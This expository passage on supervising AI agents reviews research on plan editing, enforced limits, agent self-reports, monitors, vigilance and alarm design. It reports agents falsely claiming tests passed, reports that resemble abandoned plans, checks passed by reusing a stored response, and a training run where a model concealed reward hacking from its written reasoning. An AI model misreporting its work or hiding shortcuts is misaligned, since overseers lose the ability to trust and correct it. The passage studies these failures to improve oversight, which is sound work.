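Before acting, many agents can write a plan for the supervisor to correct. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps. It analyzed the results of 248 people who completed six everyday tasks in an online simulation, including paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. An agent built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. About half the participants could edit the plan. Independently of this, about half could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent worked.

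| What the participant could change | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| The actions only | 53% |
| The plan only | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but editing the plan helped in one task and hurt in another. In a currency exchange task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got a correct result, whereas 10–13% of those who could edit it did. In the alarm task, the original plan was already correct, and editing lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans.

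Being able to intervene while the agent carried out the plan helped participants most on the trip task. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent executed the plan alone, 3–6% of participants got a correct result, compared with 22–23% when they could intervene.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the six original plans had flaws. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one, including the currency plan that never worked. Being able to edit did not make people's trust significantly more accurate on any of the three. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. Involvement made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence.

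The measure of misplaced trust depends on the quality of the plan, whatever the result. It counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan had flaws, yet the agent got the right result from that plan 78% of the time when left alone. Trust in the trip plan counts as correct, although that plan nearly always led to a wrong result without intervention. A good plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent will carry it out properly. Of 717 cases with a top-rated plan, about a third ended in a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

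GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date. Participants also handled simulated money and appointments, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. When plans are better, unnecessary edits can probably do more harm and the remaining flaws are harder to spot. However, users do reject many plans in real use, 39% compared with only 3% of permission prompts.

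Participants also could not return to the plan once execution had begun. One of them suggested planning, testing, observing the result and then planning again. A prototype in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by showing the plan as a diagram whose steps the user can run one at a time, edit directly or send back with comments. Thirteen employees of a research lab tried it and combined direct edits with written feedback. Several specialized agents carried out the plans, so this was not a test of a single agent. The stop after 50 customer records also lets the supervisor correct the plan after seeing what it does to real records.

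### What developers do before the agent starts

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents in their own jobs. The researchers identified four forms of oversight. Two take place before the agent starts. In a priori control, the developer sets general limits and instructions, and in co-planning, the developer works out the particular task with the agent. The other two are monitoring the agent during the work, which these developers rarely did, and reviewing the result.

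The developers differed in how much they prepared. One constantly improved a file of standing instructions that explained the project to the agent, and another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A third used the default settings. For co-planning, they asked the agent for a plan, questioned it, and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Some wrote the most important piece of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. One had learned to do this after an agent left alone made an important technical decision and, hours later, a conflicting one elsewhere in the project.

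The developers found it hard to judge how much detail to give the agent. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted to be able to set the length of the stop. Others found themselves explaining things that would be obvious to a colleague, such as which programming language to use.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, who recruited through professional contacts and referrals. A sample like this can show that a practice exists and why people adopt it, but not how common it is. The twelve worked on separate teams, and the five outsiders described similar experiences, so the practices are probably not limited to one office. Nearly all 17 used agents several times a week, and most worked at well-funded firms where the cost of running an agent hardly mattered.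 The interviewer also asked what the developers did before, during and after the agent's work, which partly explains why the answers fall into these four forms. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure whether the developers who prepared more carefully had fewer errors.

### Expertise and successful direction

Usage data can roughly link the quality of direction to results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model classified the decisions in the transcripts, rated each user's expertise and assessed whether the session succeeded. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

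Expertise here means knowledge of the task at hand. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they can specify exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong. One instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also ended better:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
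|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, by users with similar occupations. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough. Programming skill mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

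The link between expertise and success is partly a result of how the two were measured. The model rated expertise by how precisely people gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify and who corrected whom. Someone who asks the agent to run tests therefore looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the work afterwards. The results are consistent with precise briefings leading to better work, but they do not establish it. For the customer list, they suggest choosing a supervisor who knows the customers over one who knows databases.

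### Written instructions and enforced limits

Even an expert's briefing is only text that the harness passes to the model. The model usually follows it, but nothing forces it to. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent". When a limit is enforced, the surrounding software blocks a forbidden action even if the model requests it. The developers mentioned enforcing limits with a deny list, which blocks particular actions, and with a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes cannot affect anything valuable.

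Written limits are still useful. In the die-roll experiments on dishonesty, an explicit ban on misreporting was the most effective countermeasure. But a ban that usually works is not enough when one violation would be a disaster. For the customer list, the risk of losing the only copy added $500 to the expected cost of delegating. If a written ban prevented nine out of ten such accidents, $50 would remain. Giving the agent read-only access to the original removes nearly all of the risk and takes a few minutes to set up.

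Software should enforce a limit when a single violation could do serious or permanent harm and a program can recognize the violation without judgment. This covers deleting originals, sending messages, spending money, publishing anything and reading confidential data that the task doesn't require. Limits that depend on meaning have to remain in writing. The customer list needs both kinds:

| Limit | How to set it |
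|---|---|
| Leave the original list unchanged | Enforced: the agent's account can only read it |
| Do not contact customers | Enforced: the agent has no email tool or other outside connection |
| Stop after the first 50 records | Enforced: the agent receives only 50 records at first |
| Never merge people with different dates of birth | Both: the briefing states the rule, and a program rejects merges that break it |
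| Treat each branch of a company as a separate customer | Written: recognizing a branch takes judgment |

Enforced limits also have weaknesses, since they can block legitimate work and cover only what somebody thought of in advance. A deny list that blocks the usual command for deleting files may not stop an agent that can write and run its own program to delete them. Restricting what the agent's account can reach is therefore safer than listing forbidden commands. The briefing should also explain what to do when the software refuses an action. As in Miller's rule for subordinates, an agent that cannot finish the job within its limits should report this and not look for a way around them.

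## What the agent must report to its supervisor

A supervisor who doesn't watch every tool call still needs to know what the agent has done, why it did it and how the job is likely to end. Psychologists call this situation awareness, and much of the research on what machines should show people starts from it.

### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, set out the standard definition of situation awareness in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). It has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and predicting what will happen next. For example, a pilot reads the fuel gauge, realizes the tank is emptier than it should be at this point in the flight, and predicts the aircraft will not reach its destination. A pilot who misreads the gauge will probably get the understanding and the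 prediction wrong as well.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, used the same levels to specify what an agent should show. At the first level, the agent shows its goals, its plan and its current actions. At the second, it shows its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. At the third, it shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. The customer-list agent could provide all three when it stops after the first 50 records:

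| Level | What the agent shows |
|---|---|
| 1. What it is doing | Checked 50 records, merged nine pairs and set two records aside |
| 2. Why | The merged pairs have matching names and dates of birth. The two set aside have no date of birth. |
| 3. What it expects | About 180 merges and 40 records set aside in the whole list. Least certain about people who appear under two surnames. |

The forecast is useful because someone will have to settle the 40 records by hand, which takes 24 minutes at the speed of the manual method. But the forecast is uncertain. Two of the first 50 records had no date of birth, and if those 50 are typical of the list, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The briefing required the agent to stop if the share exceeded 10%, so it may still have to stop, which a supervisor who saw only "about 40" would not expect.

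Unlike Endsley's levels, which describe what a person knows, the levels in the Army model describe what a screen shows. A supervisor can skim a complete display and learn little from it, so the value of transparency depends on whether it helps people make better decisions.

### Experiments with more and less transparent agents

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the Army model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty participants directed simulated unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that proposed two plans for each mission and recommended one. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning,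 and the third also added its uncertainty.

Participants made better choices and trusted the agent more as the display became more transparent. Their workload and response times did not increase. Because each display included everything in the previous one, the experiment could not isolate the effect of information about uncertainty.

Showing a supervisor more of an agent's reasoning does not always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 participants guide a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages from their commanders. An agent suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, a second also saw the reasons, and a third saw the reasons and further detail about the information behind them. The second group did better than the first and showed less automation bias, the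 tendency to accept a system's output without checking it. The third group did worse than the second and showed more automation bias. Its participants may have been too busy to interpret the extra detail and accepted the suggestions instead.

A later review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, found promising effects of transparency on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people supervised an agent or responded to its proposals. The evidence therefore supports showing the agent's reasons and expected results. It gives less support to the idea that more detail leads to calibrated reliance, which means relying on the agent when it is reliable and not otherwise.

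In these experiments, the researchers controlled what the displays showed, but the supervisor of an AI agent gets much of the same information from text the agent writes.

### When the agent writes the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that theories of trust in automation assumed a designed display. But an AI agent writes both its plan and its self-report, and only the execution log is independent of it.

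The study, dated September 2026, compares the three records in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The researchers treated the agent's last message as its self-report and used a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to split each report into separate claims.

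The measure of omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Each claim can match at most one action. Suppose the customer-list agent makes 20 tool calls: it reads the list once, searches it six times, merges nine pairs and runs four checks. It then reports, "I read the list, merged nine pairs and checked the result." These three claims match three actions, so the omission is 17 out of 20, or 85%. Many supervisors would still consider the report a fair summary.

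In the 5,115 sessions where the researchers could measure omission, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission follows from the reports' length, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions must omit at least 93% of them, however well the agent chooses its claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report must be shorter than a log, and are more interested in how much shorter it is and what it leaves out.

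Another test measured how much of the log a reader could recover from the report. The reader was again Claude Haiku 4.5, not a person. It listed the types of action the report implied, choosing from six, such as reading, writing and running commands. The F1 score is high only if the list is both accurate and complete. The average was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.14. Length affects this score too, because a perfectly accurate list of four actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59.

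These figures show that a supervisor cannot reconstruct the agent's process from its closing message, but they do not show that the message is misleading. They also suggest that incomplete reports are a poor guide to which jobs need checking. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

### Drift toward the plan

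Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether an agent's report resembles what the agent did or what it had planned to do when the two differ. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps.

They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of the six action types. They then calculated an index for each report by taking the share of its sequence that appears in the same order in the plan and subtracting the share that appears in the same order in the log. Suppose the customer-list agent plans to read the list, merge the duplicates and run a check. It reads, merges, reads again and merges again, but never runs the check. It then reports that it did the three planned steps in order. All three are in the plan but only two are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive index means that the report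 is closer to the plan than to the log.

The index measures how much more closely an agent's report resembles its plan than the work it did. The median over 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But the index rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55, and in the sessions with the greatest departures, reports resembled the abandoned plan more than the work.

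The measure itself produces part of this pattern. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log. The index can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, whatever it reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but this does not remove the effect. The comparison also uses broad types of action, so a report can move closer to the plan without containing a false statement. The result is a reason to compare the plan with the log directly, but it is weak evidence that agents misreport what they did.

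Departing from a plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35), so it was not a sign of bad work either. A good agent may drop a step because it finds the step unnecessary. The supervisor agreed to the original plan, so they need to know about the change and can then judge whether the reason for it is good.

### Claims without support in the log

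The study also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported. Simple rules matched claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the rest. To check the model, the researchers hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the model on only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported, while the researchers judged 36% to be.

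Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The hand-coded figure cannot replace it, because the sample contained only claims that the rules had failed to match, and those were not chosen at random. The omission figure also relied partly on the model's matches, so if the model matched claims too generously, the true figure is even higher.

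One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log contains only commands that inspected an earlier run. The log did support a claim that an agent had committed a merge, because it contained the commands for doing so.

About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug, and only about 5% concerned things the agent had not done. Outcome claims are harder to check than action claims. The log can show that the agent merged two records, but the claim "the list contains no duplicates" needs to be supported by a later check for duplicates.

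### Displays of the agent's steps

A supervisor who distrusts the closing message can read the trace, a running account of the agent's steps that many products display. The trace usually mixes records made by the software, such as screenshots, with the agent's own descriptions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of whether people can find errors this way. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

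In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed the trace's report that the agent had put three items in the cart, although there were only two. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some noticed a problem but decided not to investigate.

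The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The specification took the longest to review.

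People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment similarly trusted flawed plans. A flowchart may encourage this trust because it draws attention to the sequence of steps rather than to how the agent carried out each one.

For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full trace and compared this new display with the original one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. The published averages imply the following counts:

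| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new display did not help people catch more wrong answers. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the original display. People recognized errors somewhat faster but also became more confident, especially when they were wrong.

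All these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The effect on confidence in wrongly accepted answers was 0.85 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88). For overall confidence, the interval extends well below and well above zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use.

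A likely reason for the misplaced confidence is that the extra evidence in the display came from the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the trace, so if the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, that requirement received a green check mark.

This is the closest test so far of whether the older findings on transparency apply to AI agents. It does not confirm that a more informative display improves decisions, but it is too small to rule this out, and both displays already showed the agent's steps and reasons. No study appears to have tested whether showing an AI agent's uncertainty would help its supervisor.

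Participants did value two things that an ordinary list of steps leaves out: the agent's assumptions, which revealed other choices it could have made, and what it had looked for and failed to find. The new display therefore distinguished requirements that the evidence contradicted from requirements that lacked enough evidence.

### Decisions that the agent never mentions

A checklist can include only assumptions that someone has identified. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find important decisions that an agent made without telling its user. In one example, an agent drops incomplete records from a data set, which may be reasonable but changes which people the analysis describes. The customer-list agent would make a similar choice if it treated everyone without an email address as inactive.

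Their benchmark has three parts, each with 100 cases from software work. In the first, the researchers deleted conditions from a task document, and the model had to find behavior in the program that the remaining text did not specify. In the second, they made five changes to each program so that it no longer matched its document but still passed its existing tests. The third uses real SWE-chat sessions in which a developer later objected to something the agent had done. The model saw only what happened before the objection and had to find the decision the developer had objected to.

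Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. One measure on the real sessions was how often a monitor cited at least one of the passages annotated as evidence for the decision. With the ordinary record of the session, the monitors did this in 34% to 55% of cases. The range rose to 37% to 61% when the researchers reorganized the record, without using a model, so that each request appeared with the actions and responses that followed it. Longer sessions were harder. With the ordinary record, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third.

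Citing a relevant passage is also easier than explaining the decision. Two other language models scored how well each monitor described what the user needed to verify, and no monitor averaged more than 0.52 out of 1.

The real sessions probably understate the difficulty, because a developer had objected in every one of them and so they include no decisions that nobody noticed. Human reviewers checked the expected answers and agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions, so those answers are fairly dependable. But the sessions come from the same collection as the self-report study, so the two studies are not independent evidence about how agents behave.

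No human supervisor took part in the benchmark, and a monitor that finds more decisions may also raise more false alarms. Sun and colleagues added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five research tasks. In one, checks of an online service passed only because Codex had reused a stored response without ever contacting the service. Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks with the added review and in none without it. This shows that the method can work, but the five cases were selected, so they can't establish how often it does.

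A second model could search the customer-list log for unreported decisions, and the supervisor could review what it found. But even the best monitors missed the evidence in about four out of ten real sessions, so the supervisor would still need to do their own check if the model found nothing.

### Penalizing what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal a shortcut that the final report omits. The usefulness of this reasoning depends partly on how the developer trained the model. The evidence comes from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

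Google examined a small training run that exposed the model's written reasoning to the training process, which put pressure on the model not to write about shortcuts. In these shortcuts, known as reward hacking, the model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test cases. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's writing, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

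In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The model had learned to leave out the evidence but took no fewer shortcuts.

The run was not part of any production model, so its percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon or any other product. It also concerned written reasoning, not reports to a supervisor. Still, it shows that training can lead a model to write reasoning that does not match what it does. A supervisor usually cannot tell whether a developer has trained an agent in this way, so reasoning that contains no sign of a shortcut is weak evidence that the agent took none. Reports could become unreliable in the same way if a developer rewarded agents for reports that users liked, though Google did not test this.

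### A reporting format

A useful report directs the supervisor's attention to the parts of the work that most need judgment. It can do this under four headings: deviations from the plan, irreversible actions, unresolved doubts and work not done. Each entry should link to the execution log, so that the supervisor can see what happened without relying on the agent's description. For the customer list, with invented entries, the report might look like this:

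| Heading | Entry | Link to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations from the plan | Compared 140 records by telephone number instead of postcode, because they had no postcode | Calls 71–84 |
| Irreversible actions | Overwrote the first version of the working copy without keeping a backup. Did not change the original list. | Call 66 |
| Unresolved doubts | Merged nine pairs with the same first name and date of birth but different surnames, assuming a change of name | Calls 212–220 |
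| Work not done | Did not settle 38 records with no date of birth. Did not check whether any addresses were out of date. | Calls 301–303 list the 38 records; no call checked the addresses |

The report should also account for every record. Here the agent merged 360 records into 180, set 38 aside and left 602 unchanged, which accounts for the original 1,000. A program should count the record numbers to get this total, and the report should link to the call that ran it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly recommend that the display link each outcome to the action that verified it and mark any outcome that no action verified. "The list contains no duplicates" would then be marked as unverified unless the agent had searched the finished list.

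The software should fill in as much of the report as it can. It can compare the saved plan with the log and list planned steps that have no matching action. It can also list irreversible actions, which need not make the report much longer. In the SWE-chat sessions, a search for only a few kinds of hard-to-undo command, such as deleting a whole folder, matched 1,148 of the 355,942 tool calls (0.3%). A list for office work would also need to include messages sent, payments made and files shared outside the company.

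Doubts and assumptions are harder to extract from the log, so the agent has to describe them. The supervisor should ask for them specifically in the briefing and require the agent to write "none" if it has none. The supervisor should also ask the agent to distinguish evidence it looked for and could not find from evidence that contradicts its answer. For example, "no date of birth on file" and "the dates of birth differ" both prevent the agent from merging two records, but only the first leaves open whether the records belong to the same person.

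No one appears to have tested this combination of headings with supervisors, and the trace-display studies suggest that a tidy report could make people overconfident. Plain entries are therefore better than green check marks, and the supervisor should open some of the links even when nothing looks wrong. Reading the report and opening the most important links might take 15 minutes, which costs $12.50 at $50 an hour. If each uncaught error costs $20 and a later full review catches 70% of the remaining errors, correcting an error at this stage saves an average of $6 (30% of $20), so the report has to lead to just over two corrections to cover the time spent on it. If each uncaught error costs $100, one correction is enough.

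## Watching the agent while it works

To catch an agent's mistake in progress, the supervisor has to watch its tool calls as they happen, because a report comes too late to prevent the mistake. People are poor at watching for rare events, and in some conditions they do worse when the system they are watching is steady.

### The vigilance decrement

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied the problem for the armed forces in the 1940s, because radar operators seemed to miss more targets toward the end of a watch. In his best-known experiment, people watched a blank dial for two hours as its pointer moved one step each second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about one in six of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than one in four after that.

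This decline in detection over a watch is called the vigilance decrement. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited comes from Mackworth's work. Later researchers found a similar decline in people who monitored semi-automated trains, monitored industrial processes or watched computer networks for intrusions.

No study appears to have measured the vigilance decrement in people watching an AI agent. There are reasons to expect it to differ from the one Mackworth found. His signal was gone within a second, while a command stays on the screen or in the log, and text varies more than a pointer on a dial. But a supervisor has to understand a command to see that it is wrong, whereas Mackworth's watchers only had to notice the pointer make a double jump.

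### Complacency

Complacency, like time on watch, is part of the problem. It means checking a usually reliable system less often than its real failure rate warrants. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, distinguishes the two.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the software caught stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

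People whose software varied in reliability caught about 82% of the malfunctions the software missed, compared with about 33% for people whose software had constant reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. Reliable automation therefore did not cause the misses unless people also had other work to do.

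People can become worse at catching automation's failures as it becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. This complacency also appears in experts, so experience alone doesn't prevent it.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found no link between how reliable an automated system was and how much people's minds wandered while supervising it. The researchers, who tested 16 volunteers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, had expected more mind wandering with more reliable automation. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the result holds, warning supervisors that an agent is unreliable may make them look more often without making them think about what they see.

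### When looking rarely is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures do not prove complacency. Someone with several things to do has to divide their attention, and they should look least often at whatever seldom goes wrong. They will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency, a researcher must calculate the best rate of looking and then find that people look less often than that.

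For example, suppose checking the customer-list agent's work takes one minute, which costs $0.83 at $50 an hour. The agent goes wrong once every ten hours on average, such as by starting to treat two branches of a company as one customer. The fault then does $120 of damage for each hour it goes unnoticed.

Let c be the cost of a look, f the number of faults an hour, h the damage done by an unnoticed fault in an hour, and T the number of hours between looks. A fault begins halfway between two looks on average, so the total cost per hour is c/T + fhT/2. This is lowest when T = √(2c/fh), which comes to about 22 minutes:

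| Time between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Expected damage, per hour | Total | Faults noticed within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $10.00 | $0.50 | $10.50 | 100% |
| 22 minutes | $2.27 | $2.20 | $4.47 | 23% |
| 60 minutes | $0.83 | $6.00 | $6.83 | 8% |

Watching continuously would cost $50 an hour, while checking just once an hour keeps the damage down to $6. Yet in an experiment that allowed five minutes to respond, a supervisor with the best possible schedule would miss 77% of the faults, and the experimenter might call that supervisor complacent.

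The best interval between checks also depends on how reliable the agent is. It is seven minutes for an agent that goes wrong once an hour, and about three times as long for one that is ten times as reliable.

The objection is logically sound, but it does not refute the 1993 result. Some people whose software had constant reliability were using software that missed many malfunctions, so they had good reason to check often. The groups differed in whether reliability changed, and people responding only to the average failure rate would not have treated software with constant reliability so differently.

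Parasuraman and Manzey replied in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They accepted that a claim of complacency needs a standard for how much checking is enough, and cited experiments that had one. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person would have to inspect to verify each diagnosis, and the software recorded which ones the person opened. Participants inspected fewer readings than they needed to, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis were among those who checked least.

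Participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked significantly more than those who had only been told it could fail. They still didn't check enough to verify everything.

This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because the experiment's standard was complete verification, which is not always worth the effort. If the aid is almost never wrong and a mistake would do little harm, the best policy may be to skip some of the readings. The dispute has still changed the definition of complacency. In the paper on measuring it, people now count as complacent only if they monitor less than is optimal or below some normative rate.

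The agent's fault rate, f, is the riskiest quantity for a supervisor because nobody knows it in advance. A supervisor who believed the agent was ten times as reliable as it is would check it every 71 minutes and lose $7.78 an hour instead of $4.47. Checking less often also means seeing fewer faults, so the mistaken belief can last a long time. Neither the effect of constant reliability nor the benefit of encountering failures in training seems to have been tested with AI agents.

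### Why alarms do not remove the problem

If people cannot watch an agent, software could monitor it and alert them to dangerous actions. But because most of an agent's actions are harmless, even a fairly accurate alarm can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose one action in 500 is harmful, and an alarm flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 actions, it would flag 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so only 18 of its 517 alerts, about 3.5%, would be real.

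A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each alert needs over four hours to read them all, or 14 minutes for each real one. Reading them is worthwhile if a harmful action costs more than about $12. But a person who has just dismissed 28 false alerts in a row may not read the 29th carefully.

There are two ways to improve the share of real alerts. One is to make the alarm less sensitive. The other is to let the agent carry out plainly safe actions without any check, so that the alarm judges only the rest:

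| Arrangement, for 10,000 actions | Alerts | Share that are real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of harmful and 5% of harmless actions | 517 | 3.5% | 2 |
| Less sensitive: flags 60% and 0.5% | 62 | 19% | 8 |
| Original alarm, after a list of safe actions removes 80% of the harmless ones | 118 | 15% | 2 |

The second way is better here because it misses no more harmful actions than before, as long as the list of safe actions has no mistakes. The original alarm would have to flag fewer than one in 500 harmless actions for half of its alerts to be real.

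*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper on how people misuse and neglect automation, attributes much of the neglect to false alarms. Designers often choose the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the danger is, and people then stop using the system. The opposite mistake is to rely on the absence of an alarm. In the example, only about one in 4,700 unflagged actions is harmful, but a supervisor reassured by that rate no longer looks for the two harmful actions that remain.

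Makers of coding agents already combine these measures. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses lists of permitted commands and a sandbox to handle many actions, and a classifier to judge those that need more context. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. It sends the reason to the agent first, and the agent can often find a safer way to do the job. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. These are Cursor's own figures, and they don't measure how often the classifier is right. The arithmetic of rare events applies to AI agents as it does to cockpits, but these figures don't show whether people supervising agents come to ignore alerts at the same rate as pilots.

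### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One person sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually exact record of what the supervisor did while nothing seemed to be happening.

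The operator had completed the same 11.2-mile route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, the operator had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the car had driven itself for the last 19 without handing back control. While the car was moving, the operator looked down toward the bottom of the center console 34% of the time, and streaming records show that a television program was playing on the operator's phone for the whole trip. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car to travel a third of a mile at 45 mph, and occurred on the same stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later.

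The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and discarded her previous path each time the classification changed. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software to delay hard braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash.

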